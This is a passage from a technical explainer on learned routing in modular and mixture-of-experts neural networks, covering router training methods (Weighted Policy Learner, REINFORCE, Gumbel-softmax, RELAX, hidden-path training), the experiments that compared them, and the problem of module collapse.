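where C(a) is the fraction of recent examples for which the router picked a, n is the length of the path, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.3 and the three modules on a path served 50%, 20% and 10% of recent examples, the extra rewards are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Their total can never exceed ρ, so a correct answer still matters far more than a popular path.

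In a parameter sweep, the best value of ρ was 0 for two of the three datasets and 0.3 for the third. The zeros are not very surprising, because when sharing a module between tasks makes more answers correct, the ±1 reward already encourages it. The extra term rewards sharing whether or not it helps, and it gives the largest rewards for modules that are already popular, which can push every task onto the same path. In later work Rosenbaum tried negative weights, which reward diversity instead. On CIFAR-100, weights from −0.3 to 0.3 made no discernible difference, and on a language task they changed the speed of learning more than the final accuracy. I would therefore not read much into the exact values from the sweep.

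### One agent per task is a game

The version that worked best splits the router into one agent per task. Each agent has a table with one row per depth, and each row gives the probability of choosing each module at that depth. On CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks, three depths and 20 modules per depth, the tables hold 1,200 probabilities in all.

The agents affect each other through the modules they share, though they never communicate. Suppose the agent for aquatic mammals has settled on module 4 because it gives good answers. The agent for vehicles then starts sending examples through module 4, and backpropagation adjusts the module to suit vehicles. The first agent's reward for the same choice drops. Abdallah and Lesser (2014), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, describe the general problem with a player who earns 10 from one action and 8 from another until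 a second player changes strategy, after which the same actions earn 7 and 9. The guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning hold only when each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution, and here the distributions change as the other agents learn.

At best, such learners can usually reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. This doesn't guarantee the best set of paths. For example, two tasks might both do better if they moved to a new module together, even though neither would gain by moving alone.

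### The Weighted Policy Learner

Abdallah and Lesser designed the Weighted Policy Learner for agents that observe only their own rewards. In a routing network, each agent applies it after every example, once for each decision on the path. The probability of the chosen module is π(a), the running average of the returns from that choice is R̂ (initially 0), and the learning rate is λ.

1. Compute the return R, which is the final reward plus any sharing rewards from this decision onwards.
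2. Update the average: R̂ ← (1 − λ)R̂ + λR.
3. Compute the surprise: Δ = R − R̂.
4. If Δ is negative, multiply it by π(a). Otherwise multiply it by 1 − π(a).
5. Add λΔ to π(a), clip the result to between 0 and 1, and divide all the probabilities by their total so that they again add up to 1.

For example, an agent might have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three modules and pick the first, with R̂ at 0.6, λ at 0.1 and no sharing reward. If the answer is right, R̂ rises to 0.64, Δ is 0.36, and the weight 0.4 reduces it to 0.144. The probability of the first module rises from 0.6 to about 0.606. If the answer is wrong, R̂ falls to 0.44, Δ is −1.44, and the weight 0.6 makes it −0.864. The probability falls to about 0.562. The failure lowers the probability by more than six times as much as the success raises it, because R̂ was already high.

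The fourth step distinguishes the method. An agent changes its policy more slowly as it approaches certainty and faster as it moves away, which damps the cycles that can arise when agents keep reacting to each other. Abdallah and Lesser showed that the method settles in standard two-player games, in a harder three-action game where earlier methods had failed, and in a simulation with 100 agents. They could not prove that it converges because the equations are non-linear, so they solved them numerically.

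The pseudocode in *Routing Networks* swaps the two weights, using π(a) for good surprises and 1 − π(a) for bad ones, although the paper's appendix gives them in the original order. Rosenbaum's thesis repeats the swapped version. If a module chosen with probability 0.01 produces a wrong answer, with Δ = −1.44 and λ = 0.1 as before, the original rule lowers its probability to about 0.009. The swapped rule subtracts 0.14 and the clipping step sets the result to zero, so the agent never tries that module again unless something else forces exploration. It is unclear from the published description which rule the experiments used. If it was the swapped one, the damping argument cannot explain why the method did well, and quick commitment to a path may have mattered more.

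### The experiments

The researchers turned three image collections into multi-task problems. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each of the ten tasks is to decide whether an image shows one particular digit. For mini-ImageNet, they drew 50 photo classes at random and split them into ten tasks of five classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, such as aquatic mammals, and each group became a task.

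Every network began with the same four convolutional layers, which all the tasks shared. Three fully connected layers followed. Only these three could be routed, and each had one randomly initialised module per task. In the fixed-sharing baselines, each task had either its own last layer or its own copy of all three fully connected layers.

The other competitor was the cross-stitch network, which Ishan Misra and colleagues introduced in 2016. It keeps one column of layers per task and mixes the columns between layers. The input to module i at layer l is

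inputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the output of module j in the layer before and the weights wᵢⱼ are learned. If wᵢⱼ is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, the tasks share nothing at these layers. This is a form of soft routing, so backpropagation can train the weights, but even a weight of 0.1 lets one task's gradient reach another task's module.

| Dataset | Tasks | Training images per task | Lead over cross-stitch (points) | Lead over best fixed sharing (points) |
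|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 3 |
| mini-ImageNet | 10 | 4,000 | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 2,500 | 7 | 11 |

The routing network won every comparison, but on MNIST its 3-point lead over fixed sharing is a better measure of what routing added than its 9-point lead over the cross-stitch network. Nine in ten MNIST images are negatives, so a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. The cross-stitch network scored 91% at most, which is hardly better than not having learned the tasks. Rosenbaum reports that it would not train well there without the separate pretraining that its designers recommend. The researchers left out that pretraining to test whether each design could learn what to share from scratch, which is a fair thing to test.

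The mini-ImageNet test set has 2,500 images, so 2 percentage points is about 50 images, averaged over three runs. The strongest result is on CIFAR-100, where the tasks follow natural categories and so probably have more to share than the random groups of mini-ImageNet.

On MNIST, the ten learned paths used 7 distinct modules at the first routed layer, 4 at the second and 5 at the third, out of 10 available at each. Random choices would use about 6.5 per layer on average. Using five would not be unusual, but using four or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time. The tasks therefore do seem to have converged at the second layer. However, MNIST was the dataset with ρ = 0.3, so the router was rewarded for this convergence. The paths could not merge completely, because two tasks on the same path would give the same answer to every image, and for an image of a 3, one task must answer "yes"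 and the other nine "no".

### A path for each task, not for each input

The best-performing router chose modules from the task and depth alone, although its state could also have included the image's representation. After training, every image in a task therefore takes the same path, and the CIFAR-100 network uses at most 20 of its 20³ = 8,000 possible paths. This is closer to learning which layers the tasks should share than to composing a computation for each input. The best version also had no "pass" action, so all its paths were three modules long.

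The researchers also tried routers that used the representation. One was a single small neural network that made every decision and took the task as part of its input. Another used a dispatcher, a network that assigns each example to one of several table-based agents. Both did worse than one agent per task on CIFAR-100, though both beat soft routing. In the cases the researchers examined, the single network sent all the tasks to the same one or two modules at each depth.

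In this comparison, the routers that used the representation also had a different learning rule. They learned with REINFORCE because the Weighted Policy Learner existed only for tables at the time. Rosenbaum later adapted the Weighted Policy Learner to neural networks and compared seven training methods for routers without task labels. Even when each layer had its own router, the results stayed about 30% below those of routers that had the labels. The learning rule was therefore not the whole problem. Rosenbaum and colleagues examined the reasons in their 2019 study.

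In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the label also narrows the choice of classes, even at test time. If the label is for aquatic mammals, for example, only five of the 100 classes remain possible.

Current mixture-of-experts models route each token without a task label, and they still seem to use few paths. With N experts in each of L layers, a token could take any of Nᴸ paths, but tokens cluster into a small fraction of them, according to Apple's July 2026 summary of work on path-constrained models (listed beside its speech-recognition paper *Omni-Router*). The clusters correspond to linguistic function, so the paths in these models do depend on the input.

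### Why extra modules cost so little

A hard router picks one module per layer, so in a network with three routed layers, each training example passes forward and backward through three modules, however many each layer offers. A cross-stitch network mixes the outputs of all the modules in a layer, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of modules. With the 20 modules per layer used in the CIFAR-100 experiment, a cross-stitch network would evaluate 60 modules per example instead of 3.

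Measured training times are consistent with this. The researchers trained both kinds of network with 2, 3, 5 and 10 modules, one per task, and divided the time per epoch by the number of tasks. This time per task rose linearly for cross-stitch networks and showed no apparent change for routing networks. On CIFAR-100, routing cut training time from about 38 hours to 5.6. The speedup was about 7 times rather than 20, probably because the convolutional layers take the same time in both designs.

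Compute aside, each added module increases the memory needed for parameters. With hard routing, adding modules also spreads the training examples over more of them, so each one learns from less data. The router also has more paths to search. Going from 10 to 20 modules per layer multiplies the number of three-step paths by eight.

### PathNet, which evolves its paths

Earlier in 2017, *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) had instead used evolution to find paths. Its network also has layers of modules, but a path can include several modules per layer, typically up to three or four, and adds their outputs together. Without this cap, evolution would keep adding modules until the path filled the network.

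In one set of experiments, 64 random paths compete in repeated tournaments. Each tournament trains each of two randomly chosen paths by gradient descent on 50 batches of 16 images. A path's fitness is the share of images it classifies correctly during that training. A copy of the winner, with a few random changes to which modules it uses, replaces the loser. Evolution thus chooses which parameters gradient descent trains. Because each tournament compares whole paths, the method doesn't have to work out how much each module contributed.

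PathNet learns tasks one after another. After the first task, it freezes the best path's parameters, resets all the others to random values, and evolves a new population of paths for the second task. New paths can include frozen modules but cannot change them, so the network cannot forget the first task. A routing network trains on all its tasks together and has no such protection.

On pairs of noisy two-digit MNIST tasks, PathNet needed an average of 167 generations, compared with 195 for learning each task from scratch and 229 for fine-tuning a network trained on the first. Across Atari games, it learned the second game 1.33 times as fast as a network that started from scratch, compared with 1.16 for fine-tuning. On three navigation games, the average was 1.26, compared with 1.00 for fine-tuning. That 1.26 depends on one pair of games with a ratio of 2.95. The other five pairs average 0.93,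 which is slower than starting from scratch. PathNet was also tuned more extensively in the Atari comparison, which used its best runs out of 243 settings and the controls' best out of 45.

Fernando and colleagues suggested that policy gradients might replace the tournaments and learn paths from a description of the task. Routing networks did something similar within the year.

### Would an unlearned route do as well?

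The 2017 experiments compared learned routes with soft mixing and a few fixed ways of sharing layers, but not with a random, fixed path for each task. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from good routes and how much from giving each task partly separate parameters.

In *Re-examining Routing Networks for Multi-task Learning* (2020), Limeng Cui and Aaron Jaech argued that routing networks succeed only when a few key assumptions hold, and that otherwise the difficulty of learning a good route can outweigh its benefit. In those cases, a simple routing strategy of their own, which involves no learning, gave the best results. Their conclusion does not overturn the CIFAR-100 result, but it does mean that learning routes has to improve results enough to justify the added difficulty. A fixed route keeps most of the advantages of hard routing, including low compute and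 the separation of conflicting tasks, and the modules can train from the first step without their paths changing.

*Many Task Learning with Task Routing* (2019) gives each task its own fixed, structured random sub-network. In *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023), Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel observe that models with learned routing often do worse than both models that route by a fixed heuristic and ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. They suspect the cause is how models with learned routing estimate gradients for a discrete choice.

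## How a discrete choice of module is trained

A hard router gets no gradient from backpropagation because small changes in its scores rarely change its choice. Suppose it scores two modules θ₁ = 0.405 and θ₂ = 0 and runs the one with the higher score. The loss is the same for every positive θ₁, so its derivative with respect to θ₁ is zero. When θ₁ falls below 0, the router switches to module 2 and the loss jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist at θ₁ = 0.

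Most remedies start by making the choice random. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ),

which here are 0.6 and 0.4, and the router draws a module from them. If module i earns reward rᵢ, the expected reward J = Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ changes smoothly with the scores, and its gradient is

∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

If the reward is 1 for module 1 and 0 for module 2, then J = 0.6 and the gradient for θ₁ is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. But this formula requires the reward of every module, or of every path when modules are chained. With ten modules and six steps, that takes a million forward passes for each training example. Practical methods run only one path or a few.

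### REINFORCE and its baseline

REINFORCE estimates the gradient from a single draw. It rests on the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that the router can sample:

∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

So the router draws a module a, sees its reward, and uses

ĝ = (r(a) − b) ∇log π(a)

as its estimate. The number b is a baseline. It doesn't change the average of the estimates, because the average of ∇log π(a) is zero, but it can make them much less noisy. For a softmax, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ₁ is 1 − π₁ if the router drew module 1 and −π₁ if it drew module 2. The table works through the two-module case.

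| Module drawn | Probability | Reward | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, b = 0.6 | Estimate, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance | | | 0.0384 | 0.0096 | 0 |

All three versions of the estimate average 0.24, the exact gradient. Without a baseline, the router learns nothing when it draws the bad module, because a reward of zero makes the estimate zero. A baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.6, cuts the variance to a quarter of its value without a baseline. A baseline of 0.4 removes the variance completely, but with three or more modules, no single baseline can generally do this.

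The baseline matters more when rewards are large compared with their differences. If the two modules' rewards were 11 and 10, the exact gradient would still be 0.24, but the estimates without a baseline would be 4.4 and −6, with a variance of about 26. A baseline of 10.6 brings the variance back to 0.0096.

The expected reward is unknown, so designers approximate it with a running average of past rewards or a small network trained to predict the reward from the input. Even then, the gradient estimates stay noisy. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) attributes this noise to REINFORCE using only the final outcome, without information about how that outcome depends on the choice. Needing only the outcome is also REINFORCE's main strength, since the reward can come from anything that returns a number.

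### Learning what each module is worth

A router can also learn the value of each module directly and pick the most valuable. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after applying module a in state s. After each choice it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + λ[r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that the module produced, r is any reward received at this step and λ is the learning rate. At the last step there is no next state, so the target is the final reward. The update is a regression towards the target, so it needs no gradient through the choice of module. The router usually picks the module with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random.

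The update uses the best next module, regardless of which one the router then picks. For this reason *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes Q-learning as off-policy, meaning that it can learn from choices made under an older policy. Systems that learn to play games rely on this when they use a replay buffer, a store of past states, choices and rewards that they train on many times. A router can't safely do this because every training step changes its modules. If module 4 gave a wrong answer earlier in training, the record of that answer describes module 4 as it was then. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that replay buffers are unusable for routing.

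The value estimates also go stale without a buffer. Suppose that in some state the router rates module A at 0.7 and module B at 0.5. Other inputs then train module B until it would earn 0.9 here, but its rating changes only when the router tries it in this state. If ε is 0.1, that happens on 5% of visits. If λ is 0.1, each try closes a tenth of the gap, so B's rating passes 0.7 after seven tries, or about 140 visits. Meanwhile, module A has had most of the training and may have improved as well. Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that this lag can lock in an early choice, and suggest learning the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the state under the current policy. V accounts for the general improvement of the modules, which keeps the differences between them small enough for the router to keep trying alternatives.

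Stale routes are again a problem when large language models are trained with reinforcement learning. A mixture-of-experts model writes answers and then trains on them for several steps while its router changes, so it may learn from an answer using different experts from the ones that produced it. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared three remedies on a Qwen2.5 model. Freezing the router stops the drift but also stops the router learning. Copying the old router's scores has the same drawback, since no gradient reaches the current router. The third remedy stores which experts ran and makes the current model use the same ones, but the current router still computes its own scores, so it can learn.

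### Gumbel-softmax

Backpropagation would work if the random choice were a smooth function of the scores. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, came close to this by moving the randomness out of the choice. For each module, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log u). The module with the highest value of log πᵢ + gᵢ is then an exact random draw from the probabilities π. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so the only step that blocks the gradient is picking the maximum. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

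yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close y is to a single choice. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and draws of u = 0.5 and 0.7, the noisy scores are −0.144 and 0.115, so module 2 has the higher score. Its weight is only 0.56 at τ = 1, but rises to 0.63 at τ = 0.5 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature gives nearly discrete choices but noisy gradients, and a high temperature does the opposite. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high τ and lower it during training.

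While the weights are soft, every module has to run. The straight-through version runs only the winning module in the forward pass and uses the gradient of the soft weights in the backward pass. The idea goes back to Bengio, Léonard and Courville's *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They wanted to save computation by switching off large parts of a network, and they copied the gradient past the random step as if the step were not there.

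This shortcut makes the gradient biased, meaning wrong on average as well as noisy. The toy modules f₁ and f₂ return 4 and 5 at x = 2. Suppose the target is 4.45, the loss is half the squared error, and the router again picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Module f₁ is closer to the target, so its score θ₁ should rise, and the exact gradient of the expected loss for θ₁ is −0.012. The plain straight-through estimate averages +0.012, which lowers θ₁. The estimate is computed as if the router could blend the modules' outputs. The average output, 4.4, is below the target, so on average the estimate raises the score of f₂, which has the larger output, even though f₂ is further from the target than f₁. It also uses both modules' outputs, so in this form the module that was not chosen still has to run during training.

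A biased gradient estimate is often worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained a network to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using 20 discrete variables with ten options each. REINFORCE, which is unbiased, reached a loss of 73.1, the plain straight-through estimator 61.8, Gumbel-softmax 59.0 and its straight-through version 59.7.

*Question Guided Modular Routing Networks for Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to routing. Its router uses the question to set a separate on/off gate for each module in an image network. Because each gate has only two options, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid with logistic noise. The whole model is trained by backpropagation without expert layouts, and it did well on CLEVR.

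Training with Gumbel-softmax can also fix the choice of module too early. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a router had to choose among four frozen logic modules, using XOR or AND depending on one input. With straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the router settled early on a poor assignment and stalled at 88.5% accuracy. Because the modules were correct and frozen, changes to them during training can't explain this failure.

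### RELAX, and a test against exact gradients

RELAX, the method of Grathwohl and colleagues, tries to combine the correct average of REINFORCE with the low noise of a smooth relaxation. It trains a small network c, the surrogate, to imitate the reward. For a hard choice a made from a relaxed sample z, it draws a second relaxed sample z̃ that would have led to the same choice, and computes

ĝ = [r(a) − c(z̃)] ∇log π(a) + ∇c(z) − ∇c(z̃).

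The first part is REINFORCE with the surrogate as its baseline. A baseline that depends on the choice would normally shift the average, but the last two terms correct the shift exactly. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the surrogate computes, and a good surrogate shrinks the noisy first part. The method trains the surrogate to reduce the average square of the estimate, which is the same as reducing the variance because the surrogate can't change the average. An earlier method, REBAR, used a scaled copy of the reward function as the surrogate, so it needed a reward that is known and differentiable.

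In 2019 Rosenbaum and colleagues tested these estimators on problems small enough to compute the exact gradient. For each number of options k, they drew 22 random reward functions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and 22 random policies. For each pair they sampled 22k gradients per method and measured their variance and their squared error against the exact gradient. The temperature was 0.5, and the REINFORCE baseline was a running average of the rewards.

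Gumbel-softmax had much lower variance than REINFORCE but a larger error, so its bias outweighed the reduction in variance. RELAX had very low variance when there were many options, but a much higher error than both of the others. The researchers suggest that its surrogate had too little training. This doesn't quite fit the proof, because a bad surrogate should increase RELAX's variance without changing its average. Low variance with high error points to bias, so the implementation may be at fault. The test is weak evidence of how the methods compare when the modules are learning too, which the next section covers.

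More recent work suggests that the number of options determines whether bias or noise matters more. ReinMax refines the straight-through estimator to reduce its bias, but adds noise. In one measurement in *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026), ReinMax's estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through. Wang and Bui built a less noisy but more biased variant and tested it by training networks to compress images of digits into discrete variables. The variant reached the lowest training loss when each variable had 16 or 64 options, but less biased methods did better when each had four. If this carries over to routing, a router with a few modules should use a nearly unbiased method, and one with dozens should use a less noisy method even if it is somewhat biased.

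### The path as a hidden variable

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided the gradient through the choice altogether. They treated the path a as a hidden variable, something that helped to produce the answer but that the training data doesn't record. The probability of the right answer y is then a sum over all paths:

p(y|x) = Σₐ p(y|x, a) p(a|x)

Here p(a|x) is the router's probability for the path, and p(y|x, a) is the probability that the modules on that path assign to the right answer. The sum over paths usually has too many terms to compute. For example, one image network picks 2 of 10 modules in each of five layers, which gives 10¹⁰ combinations.

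They therefore maximise a lower bound. For any probability distribution q over paths,

log p(y|x) = log Σₐ q(a) · [p(y|x, a) p(a|x) / q(a)] ≥ Σₐ q(a) log [p(y|x, a) p(a|x) / q(a)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when q(a) is the probability of the path given both the input and the right answer. REINFORCE, with the log-probability of the answer as its reward, maximises the same bound with q fixed to the router's distribution, which is not conditioned on the answer.

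Kirsch and colleagues restrict q to a single path a* for each training example. The bound then reduces to log p(y|x, a*) + log p(a*|x). Training starts by giving every example a random path and alternates between two steps:

1. **Reassign paths.** For each example in a small batch, draw several paths from the router (ten in the language experiments). Among these and the stored path, keep the one with the highest p(y|x, a) p(a|x).
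2. **Train on the stored paths.** Take several gradient steps (15 in the language experiments) that make the modules on a* better at producing the answer, and make the router more likely to choose a*.

Suppose the router gives two paths probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the modules on those paths give the right answer with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.2, so the first step picks the second path, even though the router gives the first a higher probability. The second step then trains the router as an ordinary classifier with the second path as the label. The log-likelihood is log 0.26 ≈ −1.35. The lower bound is −1.61 when q puts all its probability on the second path, and −1.66 when q equals the router's probabilities.

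The first step scores the stored paths again with the current modules, so they don't become outdated as stored rewards do. The method needs extra computation, up to eleven forward passes per example each time it reassigns paths. If it takes too few gradient steps between reassignments, the network falls into module collapse, where nearly all inputs go to one or two modules.

The group tested the method by training a small recurrent network to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a text collection of 0.9 million words. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty, roughly as the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, so lower is better. Noisy top-k, then the standard method for mixtures of experts, adds noise to the scores and learns through the weights of the selected modules.

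| Method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 modules | 3 of 15 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-path training | 236.8 | 229.7 | 246.5 |
| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k | 338.3 | 422.6 | not reported |

A network with one fixed module scored 247.4, and one with three fixed modules scored 241.3. Choosing 1 of 15 modules beat even the three-module network, which did three times as much computation in its modules. Hidden-path training improved with more modules to choose from, but REINFORCE did not. Picking three modules at once was worse than picking one of 15. The modules had only eight units each, so the test covers only very small models.

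On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network with routing had higher training accuracy than the network without it, but not higher test accuracy, because the router had overfitted to specific features of the training images. A more constrained, convolutional router reduced the overfitting considerably. Better optimisation of the choice is therefore not enough on a small dataset, because it also lets the router memorise the training images.

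### What current systems use

Most mixture-of-experts models train their routers with backpropagation and skip the hard part. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, split the derivative of a top-k layer into two terms. The first covers how the weights on the chosen experts change, and the second covers how the choice itself changes. Standard training keeps the first and drops the second. With normalised weights gⱼ on the chosen modules and output o, the first term is, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives it,

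∂o/∂θⱼ = gⱼ(fⱼ(h) − o) if module j ran, and 0 if it did not.

In the earlier top-2 example, f₁ and f₂ returned 4 and 5 with weights 0.625 and 0.375, and the output was 4.375. The derivative of the output is −0.234 with respect to f₁'s score and +0.234 with respect to f₂'s. It is zero for the score of f₃, which didn't run. If only one module runs, its normalised weight is always 1 and the router learns nothing, so such a model has to use the module's weight normalised over all the modules.

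This method is popular at scale because it needs one forward pass and adds no sampling noise. However, the router only compares modules it has already picked. *MoDDiT* (2026), a method for choosing which tokens an image generator processes, adds Gumbel noise to the scores early in training so that the router tries other choices. The gradient still comes only from the weight on the output.

Zhao and colleagues instead restore an approximation of the missing term. They sample a set of exactly k experts, compute each expert's exact probability of being in such a set, and pass a straight-through gradient to those probabilities. On a problem with 252 possible sets, their estimates were closer to the exact gradient than those of DenseMixer, a method that runs every expert during training, though the spreads across runs overlapped. When they fine-tuned the model OLMoE on school mathematics problems,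 it solved 50.2%, against 45.9% with standard training. On a Qwen model, both methods scored 53.3% and a router frozen throughout scored 53.4%, which suggests that a better gradient estimate helps only when training the router can improve the model.

For choices that carry no natural weight, recent systems often use straight-through Gumbel-softmax. *TriRoute* (2026) trains a language model's choice of experts through the weights, and uses Gumbel-softmax to train its choices of attention type and of how precisely to store past tokens. The model has to rescale the gradients because they differ so much in size that the attention choice would otherwise dominate. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax at every node of a decision graph.

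REINFORCE and methods derived from it remain the choice when gradients can't pass through the modules, as is typical when the modules are whole language models. *MedRouter* (2026) chooses which medical models to consult before a frozen model writes the answer. Its reward compares the answers written with and without the medical models' responses, and a learned network supplies the baseline. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router only on the outcome of the model it picked, because the other models' answers aren't available in deployment. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a language model to call others over several rounds, with a penalty for diverging too far from a reference model. In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent already learns from rewards, so REINFORCE also trains its choice of expert. Replacing a secondary straight-through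 estimator with Gumbel-softmax barely changed the success rate (93.8% against 93.6%).

Q-learning has largely dropped out. According to the 2025 survey, value-based methods are not a main component of reinforcement learning for language models.

Hidden-path training is still used in smaller systems that benefit from training the router separately. *CoRDE* (2026), a robot controller, infers how responsible each expert is for a recorded action and trains the router only to predict those responsibilities, so the controller's other gradients don't disturb the router. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) alternates between assigning clusters of data to experts and improving the experts' designs, using a predictor that needs little compute in place of full training. *MACRO* (2026) searches for better orders in which to apply a transformer's layers. It samples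 candidate routes, refits its route probabilities to favour the ones that scored well, and finally picks the most probable routes.

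## Why learned routing fails

A router with a perfect gradient estimate could still settle on bad paths, because the modules it chooses among keep changing while it learns. In their 2019 study, Rosenbaum and colleagues described five problems with training the two together:

1. Training is often unstable at the start.
2. The router may send nearly everything to one or two modules.
3. The model may fit the noise in its training data.
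4. Modules of different kinds learn at different speeds, so early results are a poor guide to later ones.
5. No single theory covers the training of both the router and the modules.

They trace the problems to two trade-offs. Sharing modules between examples allows transfer but risks interference. The router also has to balance using the module that works best now (exploitation) against trying others that might become better with more training (exploration). Unlike an action in most reinforcement learning, a module changes when the router tries it, because it trains on that example. If the example doesn't suit the module, exploration can itself cause interference.

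### Unstable early training

While the modules are still close to random, good and bad routing choices receive nearly the same reward, and the examples sent to each module have so little in common that their gradients partly cancel. Some networks in the 2019 study never got past this stage and did no better than guessing. The risk was greatest when the router had complicated inputs. A router that uses a task label has only a few cases to tell apart, but one that uses activations has to interpret vectors whose meaning shifts whenever a module changes.

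A single router that makes every decision also disrupts its own inputs. Suppose it uses only f₁ and f₂ over three steps, which gives 2³ = 8 paths, and an update then makes it prefer f₃ to f₂. Only one of the eight new paths (f₁ three times) is among the old eight, so most of the activations it had learned to route no longer occur.

This also causes trouble for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Many optimisers keep a running average of each parameter's past gradients. A module in the second routed layer can receive input from any module in the first, and its gradients may differ greatly by source, so the average combines largely unrelated gradients. In the 2019 experiments, plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages, consistently gave the best results, and some more complex optimisers failed completely.

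### Module collapse

Collapse starts when one module happens to begin slightly better than the rest, or the router happens to favour it. The router picks that module more often, so it gets more training and improves, and the router then picks it more often still. Eventually the router stops picking the other modules.

Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with points along two lines and three modules that each fit one line. For example, suppose the target is y = x for positive inputs and y = −x for negative ones, and each module multiplies its input by a trainable slope. Two modules with slopes 1 and −1 would solve the problem exactly if the router chose between them by the sign of x. But suppose the three slopes start at 0.2, 4 and −4. The target is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1.

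| Starting slope | Squared error at x = 1 | Squared error at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 9 | 25 |
| −4 | 25 | 9 |

The module with slope 0.2 is the best choice for both inputs, so the router sends both to it. Training then moves its slope to 0, the best compromise between the two lines, where the squared error is 1 at both points. This module remains the best choice throughout training because the others are still far worse. To escape, the router would have to keep sending positive inputs to the module with slope 4 until that slope fell below 2, and every attempt before then would have a higher error than the collapsed choice.

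Softmax makes collapse slow to reverse even when the neglected module is already better. Suppose two modules have rewards of 1 and 0, and the router chooses the better one with probability p. The exact gradient for the better module's score is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0. A small change in that score then changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much. If the router follows the exact gradient, p therefore grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)². At that rate, p takes about 7 units of time to reach 0.5 from 0.1, 54 from 0.01 and 506 from 0.001. The recovery time grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the starting probability, and *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) proves this for any two experts with a steady difference in quality.

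They also show that collapse need not be permanent. In a simplified model where every input has the same target and training can set each expert's output freely, the router eventually gives every expert some probability, provided that the experts learn at all. If the experts learn slowly, the router can stay close to collapse for a long time. The researchers also trained pairs of transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, and removed the part of the router's gradient that, for one class of tokens, separated a neglected expert from a comparison expert. The neglected expert then took longer to recover, whether or not the model capped the number of tokens per expert.

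### Measuring collapse

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal collapse, so Kirsch and colleagues defined two measures based on entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H[p] = −Σ p log p, is 0 when one option is certain and log M when M options are equally likely. For a batch of B inputs,

Hₐ = (1/B) Σₙ H[p(a|xₙ)] and H_b = H[(1/B) Σₙ p(a|xₙ)].

Hₐ is the router's average uncertainty about each input, and H_b measures how evenly the whole batch spreads over the modules. With several routed layers, both are averages over the layers. The table shows four routers that choose between two modules for two inputs.

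| Router | Probabilities, input 1 | Probabilities, input 2 | Hₐ | H_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides the inputs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leans one way | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

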